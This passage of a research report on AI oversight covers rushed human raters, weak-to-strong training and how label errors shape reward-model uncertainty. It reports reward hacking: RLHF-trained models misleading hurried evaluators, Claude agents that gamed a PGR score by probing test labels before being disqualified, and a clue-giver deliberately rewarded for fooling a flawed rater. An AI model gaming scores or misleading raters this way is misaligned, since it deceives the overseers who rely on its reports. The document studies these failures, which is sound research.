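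A further run kept the new model and prompts but removed the story text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the full story to learn the task. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts were enough to stop that decline. Chandna and colleagues did not test these two changes separately. In their summary, they attribute the original decline entirely to the missing text, which this run does not fully support.

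The run also does not show whether people would still be misled, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. They count reward hacking as a rise in reward accompanied by a fall in accuracy. A model whose accuracy stays at chance could still become more persuasive, and only human ratings would reveal that.

The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article imitates them realistically. They added that developers with limited computing power commonly cut long inputs, and that the team had never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. The first author pointed out that the judges in Khan and colleagues' study had not seen the story. Chandna and colleagues answered that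 those judges had other help, such as software that marked genuine quotations.

The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the model in training. A hurried reader sees only part of a story, although three minutes is enough to search for a quoted phrase, which a reward model without the text cannot do. But the time limit is supposed to represent people judging a system that knows more than they do. In the QuALITY runs, the model in training learned its behaviour from about a tenth of each story, while the evaluators had access to the whole story.

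The human ratings are still good evidence that the trained models' outputs misled careful people under time pressure, but it is doubtful whether ordinary RLHF would produce such outputs. Chandna and colleagues accept that the general risk is real, but think the missing text greatly inflated the measured effect. Their criticism of the APPS result is weaker. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

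An experimenter who limits a rater's time should make sure that the limit affects only the rater, or report everything else it affects. In a test of reward-model uncertainty, the reward model should normally receive the complete story along with the hurried rater's labels, so that the test does not mix a time limit with hidden information.

### Five minutes with an assistant

Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer a four-option QuALITY question without an AI-written argument to read. Participants were right 49% of the time, while the published estimate for people without a time limit is 93.5%. One of the five participants scored 89%, apparently because of an unusual talent for speed-reading, and the researchers excluded that person from the results. A time limit that severely handicaps one rater can therefore barely affect another.

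Before working alone, the participants answered a separate set of 100 questions while chatting with a language model that had the story in its context. A second group did the same with the MMLU exam questions described earlier, which had no time limit but often required specialist knowledge.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY in five minutes, alone | 49% | 38% | 17 points |
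| QuALITY in five minutes, with the model | 77% | 75% | 7 points |
| MMLU, alone | 57% | 54% | 6 points |
| MMLU, with the model | 75% | 80% | 12 points |

Calibration error is the average gap between people's reported confidence and how often they were right at that level of confidence. Hurried readers working alone had a large calibration error, but on average they were underconfident, knowing they had not finished the story. With the model's help, their confidence rose to match their accuracy, whereas on MMLU confidence rose above accuracy.

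This contrast may have arisen because people could check the model more easily on QuALITY than on MMLU. On QuALITY, participants asked the model for quotations or searched the story for a distinctive word it had used, such as the name of a gadget. On MMLU, they had no text to search and were not allowed to use the web. Some accepted false claims because the model sounded plausible and they didn't know enough to object.

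Participants helped by the model also scored higher than the model alone, which got 59% on QuALITY and 57% on MMLU with a simple prompt, and 67% and 66% with the best prompting method. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and proposed that participants may simply have answered the MMLU questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That would make the MMLU result weaker evidence that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

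A made-up example shows how much this strategy could raise a participant's score. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. Guessing among four options on the other 60 adds about 15 right answers, for a total of 55. If the participant instead accepts the answers of a model that is right 57% of the time, those 60 questions add about 34, for a total of 74. These totals are close to the 57% and 75% that Bowman and colleagues measured, even though the participant in the example never notices a mistake by the model. The example assumes that the model is no less accurate than usual on the questions the participant does not know.

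The evidence for this explanation is the length of the conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. If careful questioning had produced the gains, longer conversations might have led to better answers. But people also talk longer about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong, so the pattern fits the explanation without proving it. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the improvement.

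They found no such pattern on QuALITY, where participants sent about 4.5 messages whether they were right or wrong. A participant who cannot finish the story can answer few questions from memory, so the strategy would have been little use. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people under time pressure can use an unreliable model well, at least when they can check the source text. Bowman and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each question, which real raters would not learn. This seems to have taught them little, since accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

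Deference matters for reward models because it changes which labels are wrong. In the example above, all 26 of the participant's mistakes are also the model's mistakes. A second rater who defers to the same model will repeat many of them, so agreement between raters is no longer good evidence that a label is right. If developers build the reward model from a similar language model, it may also score those wrong answers highly, with little uncertainty.

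### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people had much more time and could use the web. The 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Very few participants knew any of these fields.

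For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and moved the slider again. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

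On average, the research roughly doubled the odds participants gave to the right answer. But when GPT-4's answer was wrong, they still became more confident in it, first when they read it and again after the research that was supposed to test it. Their confidence rose less overall when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference, but not enough to make them less confident in wrong answers. Final accuracy was 74% without the list of questions and 73% with it. Someone who agreed with GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%.

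Participants' written explanations suggest how this happened. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One could not settle a legal question and accepted GPT-4's answer "as more often than not, AI is correct". For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

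In the longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that they encouraged the last 39 participants to be more careful by offering them $15 for each correct answer and explicitly allowing them to research for longer than 20 minutes. Few took the extra time, and confidence in wrong answers still rose.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their average accuracy was also 73%, but individual scores varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers, while the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the narrower spread among those who saw GPT-4's answers is what we would expect if they largely adopted its judgments, including its mistakes.

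An earlier experiment by the same team suggests a remedy other than giving raters more time. The 192 participants chatted with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question, and half first read arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but those participants were more accurate on the questions where the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

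### Confidence as a warning sign

Asking raters how sure they are is probably the cheapest way to find doubtful labels. The low confidence of Bowman and colleagues' unaided readers suggests that this works reasonably well when raters lack only time. It works less well when an AI system has helped them reach their judgment.

Bowman and colleagues combined the answers of four assisted participants into a vote weighted by confidence, and most of the errors were among the answers with the highest confidence. On MMLU, the vote reached the maximum confidence on 84 of 100 questions, and 81% of those answers were right, which leaves about 16 wrong. The vote was wrong on 22 questions in total, so a developer who reviewed only the less confident answers would have found about 6 of the 22 errors. On QuALITY, the same method would have found about 3 of 14. These samples are small and the cut-off is crude.

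Wen and colleagues' evaluators became more confident in wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, and Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident after doing research. In both cases, people had something that seemed to support the wrong answer. Rater confidence may therefore be most useful early in training, before a model has learned to produce convincing mistakes. Recording it also lets experimenters check whether a reward model's uncertainty can be used to find errors that the raters did not suspect.

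### Which errors more time removes

Raters who run out of time and guess make errors that are close to random, and a reward model trained on their guesses may give predictions near 50%. Time pressure can also lead raters to fall back on a shortcut, which produces systematic error. A programmer who tries only two or three small inputs will repeatedly approve programs that fail only on large ones, and a reader who has no time to check quotations will repeatedly approve arguments that contain quotations. A reward model can learn these habits, and RLHF then favours outputs that exploit them.

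More time should remove both kinds of error if the evidence is available and the rater has the skill to use it. On QuALITY, people were 49% accurate in five minutes and 93.5% accurate without a limit, which supports this, although the two figures come from different groups. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that extra time helps much less when people lack the necessary knowledge and have already seen a plausible answer, but neither they nor Wen and colleagues compared different amounts of time. A direct test would give the same outputs to similar raters for three, ten or sixty minutes and record which errors disappeared.

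These results also affect how an experimenter should collect true labels. If people without a time limit read the AI system's answer first, they may make some of the same mistakes as the hurried raters, and the label gap will not include those mistakes. QuALITY and APPS avoid this problem because people settled QuALITY's correct answers and wrote APPS's tests before the models under study had produced anything to judge.

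## Using weaker or deliberately flawed models as raters

A weaker model can replace the human rater, as in the artificial sandwiching that Bowman described. The model trained on its labels is more capable than the rater, so it may end up doing the task better, or it may only learn to repeat the rater's mistakes.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this method at the AI company OpenAI. They wanted to study how people might supervise models much more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the people. Their procedure has three steps:

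1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels for part of the data (that is, train an existing model further on one task). This model is the rater, and it labels the rest of the data.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, called the student, on the rater's labels.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do when its labels are right.

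The rater labels only examples it did not train on, so it makes the kinds of mistakes it would make on any new example. On most tasks its labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct, so the student also learns the rater's confidence.

Burns and colleagues summarise the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − rater accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − rater accuracy)

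Suppose the rater is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has covered 12 of the 20 points between rater and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as it would have with true labels, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than its rater. The measure becomes unstable when the gap between rater and ceiling is small. If the rater had scored 78%, each extra point of student accuracy would add 0.5 to the PGR.

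PGR also doesn't measure which mistakes the student makes. On 100 two-option questions, the rater in the example is wrong on 40 and the student on 28. All 28 of the student's mistakes could be repeats of the rater's, or 20 could be repeats and 8 could be new. Counting how often the two models agree distinguishes these cases, since they would agree on 88 questions in the first and 72 in the second. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the rater's accuracy, which on a two-option task means that the student repeated more of the rater's mistakes than it made new ones.

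### Reward models and other tasks

All the models in the study were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. Students outperformed their raters in almost every combination. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 0.4 when the student was only somewhat larger than the rater, but it was close to zero with the smallest raters.

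Reward models did much worse. On the comparisons OpenAI had used to train reward models for ChatGPT, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training the student first on the text of the responses, without the preference labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points. The share recovered reached 30% to 40% when the researchers also stopped training when accuracy on the true labels peaked, which they describe as cheating because a developer would not have those labels.

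Burns and colleagues leave the reason for this difference open. It may be that the true labels in this dataset were themselves people's preferences. The ceiling model was therefore learning human habits and tastes as well as which response was better, and a student may have little prior knowledge of those habits and tastes. For the same reason, the dataset would be a poor choice for testing reward-model uncertainty. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses the same three-model design to test reward models on preferences that differ from those in training. As its title suggests, a student that beats its rater on familiar comparisons may not beat it on others.

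Another weakness of the language results is that the students' original training data may have included similar questions with human answers. To check whether this mattered, Burns and colleagues ran a small test with student image models originally trained on unlabeled pictures. The rater, an older model called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The best student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. Weak-to-strong gains can therefore occur even when the student has not already seen people do the task.

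### Rewarding the student's own confident answers

Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the rater's label, even if the student is right. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(student, rater) + α · CE(student, student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1)

CE is cross-entropy, the penalty that reward models use, extended to labels that are probabilities. The formula is equivalent to training the student on a weighted average of the rater's answer and its own, where α is the weight on the student's answer. Suppose the rater gives a 70% chance that a statement is true, the student gives 20%, and α is 0.75. The student's answer rounds to 0, so the target is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5%. Without the extra term, the target would be 70% and training would pull the student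 towards the rater's answer.

The weight on the student's own answers, α, rises from zero to its full value over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns what the task is from the rater. The cut-off for rounding moves so that half of each batch counts as true and half as false. This is reasonable for the language tasks, which had equal numbers of each, but would not suit many other tasks.

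The extra term raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest rater and the largest student, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the rater's mistakes. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Burns and colleagues report this method only for the language tasks, so whether it helps reward models is unknown. It could also make their uncertainty harder to use, because the term rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right, so fewer predictions will be near 50% even where doubt is justified.

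### AI agents search for better methods

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong training. The study used much smaller models than OpenAI had used. The rater was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot responses people had preferred.

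To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The simplest trains the strong model on all the weak labels, and another trains it only on the labels the rater was most confident about. A third, unsupervised elicitation, tries to draw answers from the strong model without relying on the rater. The fourth trains the strong model to write critiques that help the rater judge. The best result was a PGR of 0.23.

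Burns and colleagues tried to remove label errors by keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class with the highest rater confidence. This helped when the rater was about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%, even though the rater's confidence was usually well calibrated. A likely reason is that the examples kept are mostly easy ones, which teach the student little about the rest.

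Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours. Each agent had a different suggested starting point, designed and ran its own experiments, and shared its findings with the others. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, looks without labels for a pattern in the strong model's internal activity that separates better responses from worse ones. It gives more weight to examples on which this pattern agrees with the rater. It then adjusts the student to be confident and to prefer the same response whichever order the two appear in. Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, learns how much to trust the rater on each example.

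The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score each time. Some cheated by changing the prediction for a single test example and checking whether the score went up, which let them work out the true label. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Others trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score highest and used it to train the next. On a mathematics task, one agent ignored the rater and chose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. On a programming task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

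Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. But even an honest agent used the true labels indirectly each time it kept a method that scored well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The people scored 0.23 with far fewer attempts, so part of the difference between them and the agents may reflect the number of attempts.

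Results on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers took two methods from the chat task and changed only their settings. According to Anthropic, the better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the other reached 0.75 on mathematics and made programming results worse. They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

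Anthropic's summary describes the method used in the production trial as the agents' most effective, but the full study identifies it as the one that learns how far to trust the rater. That method's PGR of 0.78 was well below the best, so the trial provides little evidence about the strongest methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think the trial failed because the production model's own preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels, and they had tried only one simple way of eliciting them. In the small-model experiments, at least, the strong model could get close to its ceiling with very little help from good labels. Finding the right method without a score based on true labels remains the harder problem.

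### Which errors the student copies

A student can drop an error only if the error is hard to learn. Burns and colleagues showed this with a simplified experiment on science questions. The rater and the student were both simple classifiers that used the internal activity of the same language model, but the rater used only some of the features and the student used all of them. The student could therefore reproduce anything the rater did, and it was hardly more accurate than the rater's labels after training on them.

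The researchers then randomly flipped some of the true labels until they were exactly as accurate as the rater's. This time the student became far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a rater with 300 features, the student ended up about as accurate as that rater had been before the flips, because it dropped the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

Random label flips cancel out because nothing in a question predicts them. If a fifth of labels are flipped at random, four out of five labels on any kind of question are still correct. Collecting more labels does not fix a systematic error, because the new labels repeat it on the same kind of question.

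In an extreme version of the experiment, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating whether the rater thought the answer was correct, so copying the rater required no skill. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

Errors by ordinary weak models fall somewhere between these extremes. Larger students repeated fewer of them than smaller students did, even though larger models have more capacity to learn them. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Hunter Lang and colleagues (2024) argue that a student improves on its rater when it cannot fit the rater's mistakes without making additional ones, which could explain this result.

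A student model that copies errors from its training labels can still represent the right answer in its internal activity. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on weak labels, then used true labels to train a simple classifier on the students' internal activity. This classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the original models and 82% for models fine-tuned entirely on true labels. A reward model's internal activity may therefore contain information that its scores lack, though Burns and colleagues needed true labels to extract it.

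More labels can make a student copy more of its rater's errors. When the student was much larger than the rater, its accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a similar pattern for linear models, where a student learns too little about the task from too few labels and inherits the rater's errors from too many. In a second model, where the student has more features than the rater, additional labels help or harm depending on whether labels or features are scarcer. The harmful case resembles the hidden error log, where a reward model with unlimited labels ended up predicting its rater's choices exactly.

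### Why accuracy is a poor guide to a rater's value

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the idea of inheritance precise for students that are linear, meaning that training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of two students. In the main case, the rater's error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. The student copies the first part and drops the second:

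student's error = A + copied part of the rater's error

Here errors are average squared errors, and A is the error the student would make even with true labels. The student does better than its rater whenever the dropped part is larger than A.

Suppose A is 1 and the rater's error is 5, made up of one part of size 4 and another of size 1. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 2. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 5, the same as the rater's. The student's error differs even though the rater is equally accurate in both cases. In Li and Cai's example, two groups of raters with the same average error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6.

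Their second result is that even unlimited unlabelled data cannot always show how much error the student has inherited. They construct two situations with the same inputs, the same labels from the raters and the same trained students, but different true answers. In one, a student's error is 1 higher than its rater's, and in the other it is 3 lower. A developer would need some true labels to tell the situations apart. The theorem covers linear students and all the experiments use synthetic data, so the result does not show how often the problem arises with language models, but it does rule out any general guarantee that a developer could detect inherited errors from weak labels alone.

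What a student inherits also depends on which cases the rater labels. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. For example, most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a rater that relies on the background will fail on the minority of cows standing in sand. The researchers varied the share of such minority cases in both the rater's training data and the pool it labels for the student.

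In their theory, the student beats the rater whenever minority cases make up the same share of the pool as of the rater's training data and there are enough labels. The advantage shrinks as the two shares move apart. Suppose minority cases make up 40% of the rater's training data, 10% of the pool and 50% of the test. If the two models represent the background in completely different ways, the error caused by the background is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 for the rater and (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.09 for the student. If minority cases made up 40% of the pool, the student's error from the background would be zero.

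This student cannot represent how the rater's errors change with the background, so it learns only the average of these background-related errors over the pool. That average is zero when the pool resembles the rater's training data. When the pool differs, the average is not zero, and the student learns it as part of the task. The student may still outperform the rater if it leaves out enough of the rater's random error.

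Tests on four sets of images agreed with the theory. When the rater had learned from unbalanced data, the student gained most from an equally unbalanced pool and less as the pool became more balanced. Liu and colleagues restored much of the lost gain by retraining the student on the cases where it was most confident, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the rater less. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the rater had learned from unbalanced data but the pool was balanced, selecting confident cases removed disproportionately many minority cases, which suggests that the student was less confident where its rater was unreliable. The evidence is indirect and comes only from image models.

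### Errors that models share

A student gains little if it would have made the rater's mistakes anyway. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this overlap with a score that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated errors will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If they match on 91% instead, they are halfway between chance and full agreement, and their similarity is 0.5. The full score also accounts for the models' probabilities and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

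Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, more similar pairs gained much less from weak-to-strong training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between the rater and the untrained student, so most of the raw relationship may have had little to do with shared errors. They also note that they have not shown that similarity causes the smaller gains.

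Their breakdown of the results shows roughly how many of the rater's errors a student avoids. When the rater was wrong but the ceiling model, trained on true labels, was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it repeated a little over a quarter of these mistakes. When the rater was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. A weak rater can evidently teach a student something that training on true labels does not, so the ceiling in the PGR formula is not a strict upper limit.

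Similarity also affects models that judge answers directly. When Qwen2.5-72B marked answers to exam questions, it accepted 71% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges in the study favoured models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

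The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This matters for any experiment in which a stronger model supplies the true labels. Suppose a weak rater gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong and the stronger model makes the same mistake on 50 of them. Those 50 count as correct labels, so the label gap contains only 150 of the rater's errors. A reward model built from a similar language model may well be confident about the missing 50, and the experiment would wrongly count that confidence as justified.

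### Raters with programmed flaws

An experimenter can also decide exactly which mistakes the rater makes. Burns and colleagues did so by taking the true labels for several language tasks and flipping enough of them to match a real weak model's error rate. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- where the ceiling model was least confident
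- where the ceiling model was most confident and right

The labels were equally accurate in every version, but PGR varied widely. Students learned errors tied to question length much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. With randomly flipped labels, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

Other experimenters program how a rater reaches its verdict. One experiment used a simplified version of the party game CodeNames, in which a player gives a clue that should point to certain words and away from others. The language model Llama-2-7B gave the clues, and a separate program guessed from six good words and four bad ones. The program chose words in order of similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad one. The true score was the number of good words it found.

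The rater was a short program that estimated this score by judging which of two words was closer to the clue. A rater without flaws found the bad word closest to the clue and counted the good words that were closer still. The researchers removed or distorted parts of this procedure. A negligent rater ignored some of the bad words, a lazy one did not check all the good words, and a biased one misjudged similarity. When they trained the clue-giver with a flawed rater, the rater's score tended to keep rising after the true score had levelled off.

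They could also make the clue-giver exploit the flaw, by rewarding it for misleading the rater:

R = R_o + α(R_o − R_r)

R_o is the flawed rater's reward, R_r is the reward from a rater without the flaw, and α sets the strength of the incentive. With a rater that ignored one of the four bad words, an α of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 words but the rater's score by only about 0.05, so the rater hardly detected how much worse the clues had become. The researchers then had the clue-giver list the words it was aiming at, so that the rater only had to check that list. In this version, the effect was visible only with a more negligent rater and an α of 0.75, which lowered the true score by about 0.3.

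Unlike ordinary weak-to-strong training, this incentive produces outputs that are bad in the specific ways the rater cannot detect. The CodeNames rater supplied the reward directly, so the researchers had no reward model whose uncertainty they could examine. Training one on the rater's scores would be a simple extension.

An experimenter who fully controls the rater can change the pattern of its errors without changing their number, which is impossible with people and difficult with real weak models. The experimenter also knows why each label is wrong, for example because the rater never checked a particular word. If a reward model is confident about such a label, the experimenter can test whether it has learned to skip the same check.

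Such an experiment, however, provides no evidence about which mistakes real raters make. Burns and colleagues point out that it is trivial to choose errors that produce good results, such as random flips, but that these are very unlike the errors people would make with a superhuman system. A programmed rater responds to a confident tone or an invented statistic only if someone has programmed it to. In the CodeNames experiment, each way of helping the rater either removed a flaw completely or had no effect on it, which is rarely true of human habits. The researchers acknowledged that their code guaranteed this all-or-nothing pattern.

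A signal that works on programmed errors may therefore fail on natural ones, as the probe for planted code flaws did. Experimenters can check whether a result depends on the choice of errors by including a real weak model with the same error rate, as Burns and colleagues did. They can also base the programmed flaw on observed behaviour, as in the two-test rule that imitated hurried programmers.

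## Which rater errors a reward model's uncertainty can reveal

A developer might want to use a reward model's uncertainty to clean the training data by finding labels that the rater got wrong, or to predict where the trained model will misjudge new outputs, so that nobody relies on its scores there. These uses differ because a reward model can be right about a case whose label is wrong, having learned from thousands of other labels. It can also repeat its raters' mistakes with complete confidence. Whether it corrects or repeats the mistakes depends less on how many the raters make than on where they make them.

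### Three ways to get 200 labels wrong

Suppose a rater labels 1,000 comparisons, each with one correct answer, and gets 200 wrong. The reward model has already learned from enough similar comparisons by the same rater to predict exactly how often the rater picks each answer on any recognisable kind of case.

If the errors are unrelated to anything visible in the comparisons, the rater picks the correct answer 80% of the time on every kind of case. The model gives every correct answer an 80% chance, so all 1,000 cases look equally uncertain. Flagging half of them finds about half of the errors, the same as choosing cases at random.

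Now suppose the rater is always wrong on 200 cases of a recognisable kind, such as programs that fail only on large inputs, and always right on the other 800. The model learns both patterns and predicts the rater's label with near certainty in every case, so the developer has no uncertain cases to flag.

Finally, suppose the rater mislabels 25 of 500 easy cases (5%) and 175 of 500 hard ones (35%). The model predicts the correct answer with 95% confidence on the easy cases and 65% on the hard ones. Flagging the 500 hard cases, where the model is less confident, finds 175 of the 200 errors, but the other 325 flagged labels are correct.

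| Where the 200 errors fall | AUROC of uncertainty for wrong labels | Wrong labels that the model contradicts | Cases where the model prefers the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 0.50 | 200 | 0 |
| On 200 recognisable cases | 0.50 | 0 | 200 |
| Mostly on hard cases | 0.73 | 200 | 0 |

The two right-hand columns show why the jobs need separate tests. With random errors, a fifth of the labels are wrong, but the reward model always scores the correct answer higher. Its uncertainty doesn't help find the wrong labels, though the developer could find all 200 by checking which labels contradict the model's prediction. An experimenter who reports only an AUROC for uncertainty would miss that these errors can be found.

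Contradictions are less reliable in practice. The model may be wrong when it contradicts a label, and a model that has memorised its training labels will contradict few of them. Developers can avoid the second problem by training the model on part of the data and checking the labels in the rest. Neither method helps with the 200 recognisable cases, because the model's predictions match the rater's labels there.

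### The 50% limit

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, work out when wrong labels leave the learned choice intact. Let p be the chance that answer A is better, and let e_A and e_B be the chances that the rater errs when A or B is better. Then

P(label favours A) = (1 − e_A) · p + e_B · (1 − p)

When A is certainly better, the probability that the rater picks A is one minus the rater's error rate. Menon and colleagues prove that if the rater is wrong less than half the time on every case, and equally often in both directions, the best rule for predicting the labels is also the best rule for predicting the truth. This holds even if the error rate varies from case to case.

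The guarantee weakens as the raters' error rate approaches 50%. A model that has not learned the labels perfectly makes some avoidable mistakes in predicting them. It can make up to 1/(1 − 2e) times as many avoidable mistakes in predicting the true answers, where e is the raters' highest error rate on any case. That factor is 3.3 when e is 35% and 10 when e is 45%.

The guarantee also covers only the choice of answer, not the model's confidence. Suppose a developer wants to accept A only when it has at least a 90% chance of being better. The formula puts the right cut-off for the reward model's prediction at 74% where raters err 20% of the time and 62% where they err 35% of the time. A single cut-off for all cases will therefore be too strict for some or too lenient for others. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) shows that even purely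 random label errors distort the learned probabilities in this way, and that collecting more data does not remove the distortion.

When more than 50% of the labels in a recognisable group are wrong, the reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer there. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives an example in which an adversary ruins a learned rule by flipping just over half of the labels in selected regions. In the set of 1,000 comparisons, 200 wrong labels spread over a recognisable group of 390 cases would make the reward model prefer the wrong answer in all 390. The model would make nearly twice as many mistakes as when the rater is always wrong on 200 cases, but it would give the wrong answers in the group a probability of only about 51%, so its uncertainty would reveal these mistakes.

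A developer usually cannot check that raters stay below the limit. Im and Grigas (2023) conclude in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

### Why consistent mistakes look like knowledge

Binary entropy measures the uncertainty in a prediction with two possible outcomes:

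H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

If q is the predicted chance of one of two outcomes, the entropy of the prediction is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when q is 0.5. Entropy is the same for q and 1 − q, so it doesn't show which of the two answers the model prefers.

| Rater's error rate on a kind of case | Model's prediction for the correct answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 bits |
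| 10% | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 35% | 65% | 0.93 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| 65% | 35% | 0.93 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 0 bits |

A reward model trained on raters who are wrong 90% of the time is exactly as certain as one trained on raters who are wrong 10% of the time. Its uncertainty rises with the error rate up to 50%, then falls. This is a serious problem for a developer whose model is learning to produce convincing mistakes, because once the mistakes fool raters more than half the time, the reward model grows more certain as they become more convincing. The hurried evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had already passed that point on QuALITY, approving more than half of the trained model's wrong answers.

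When a rater makes more than one type of error, the reward model's uncertainty can be worse than chance at finding the errors. Suppose the rater is always wrong on 150 recognisable cases and makes 50 random errors among the other 850. The reward model's uncertainty is zero on the 150 cases and equally small on each of the others. The AUROC for detecting errors is then 0.125, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Flagging the 500 most uncertain cases finds only about 29 of the 200 errors, while a random choice of 500 would find about 100.

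Less extreme systematic errors can also affect training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that a reward model could learn preferences caused by raters' condition while working, such as distress after reading disturbing material. If a fraction f of the labels comes from affected raters, and their condition raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of response by δ, the average preference for that kind of response rises by f · δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a preference of 50% becomes 53%, and the difference between the two responses' scores grows by about 0.12.

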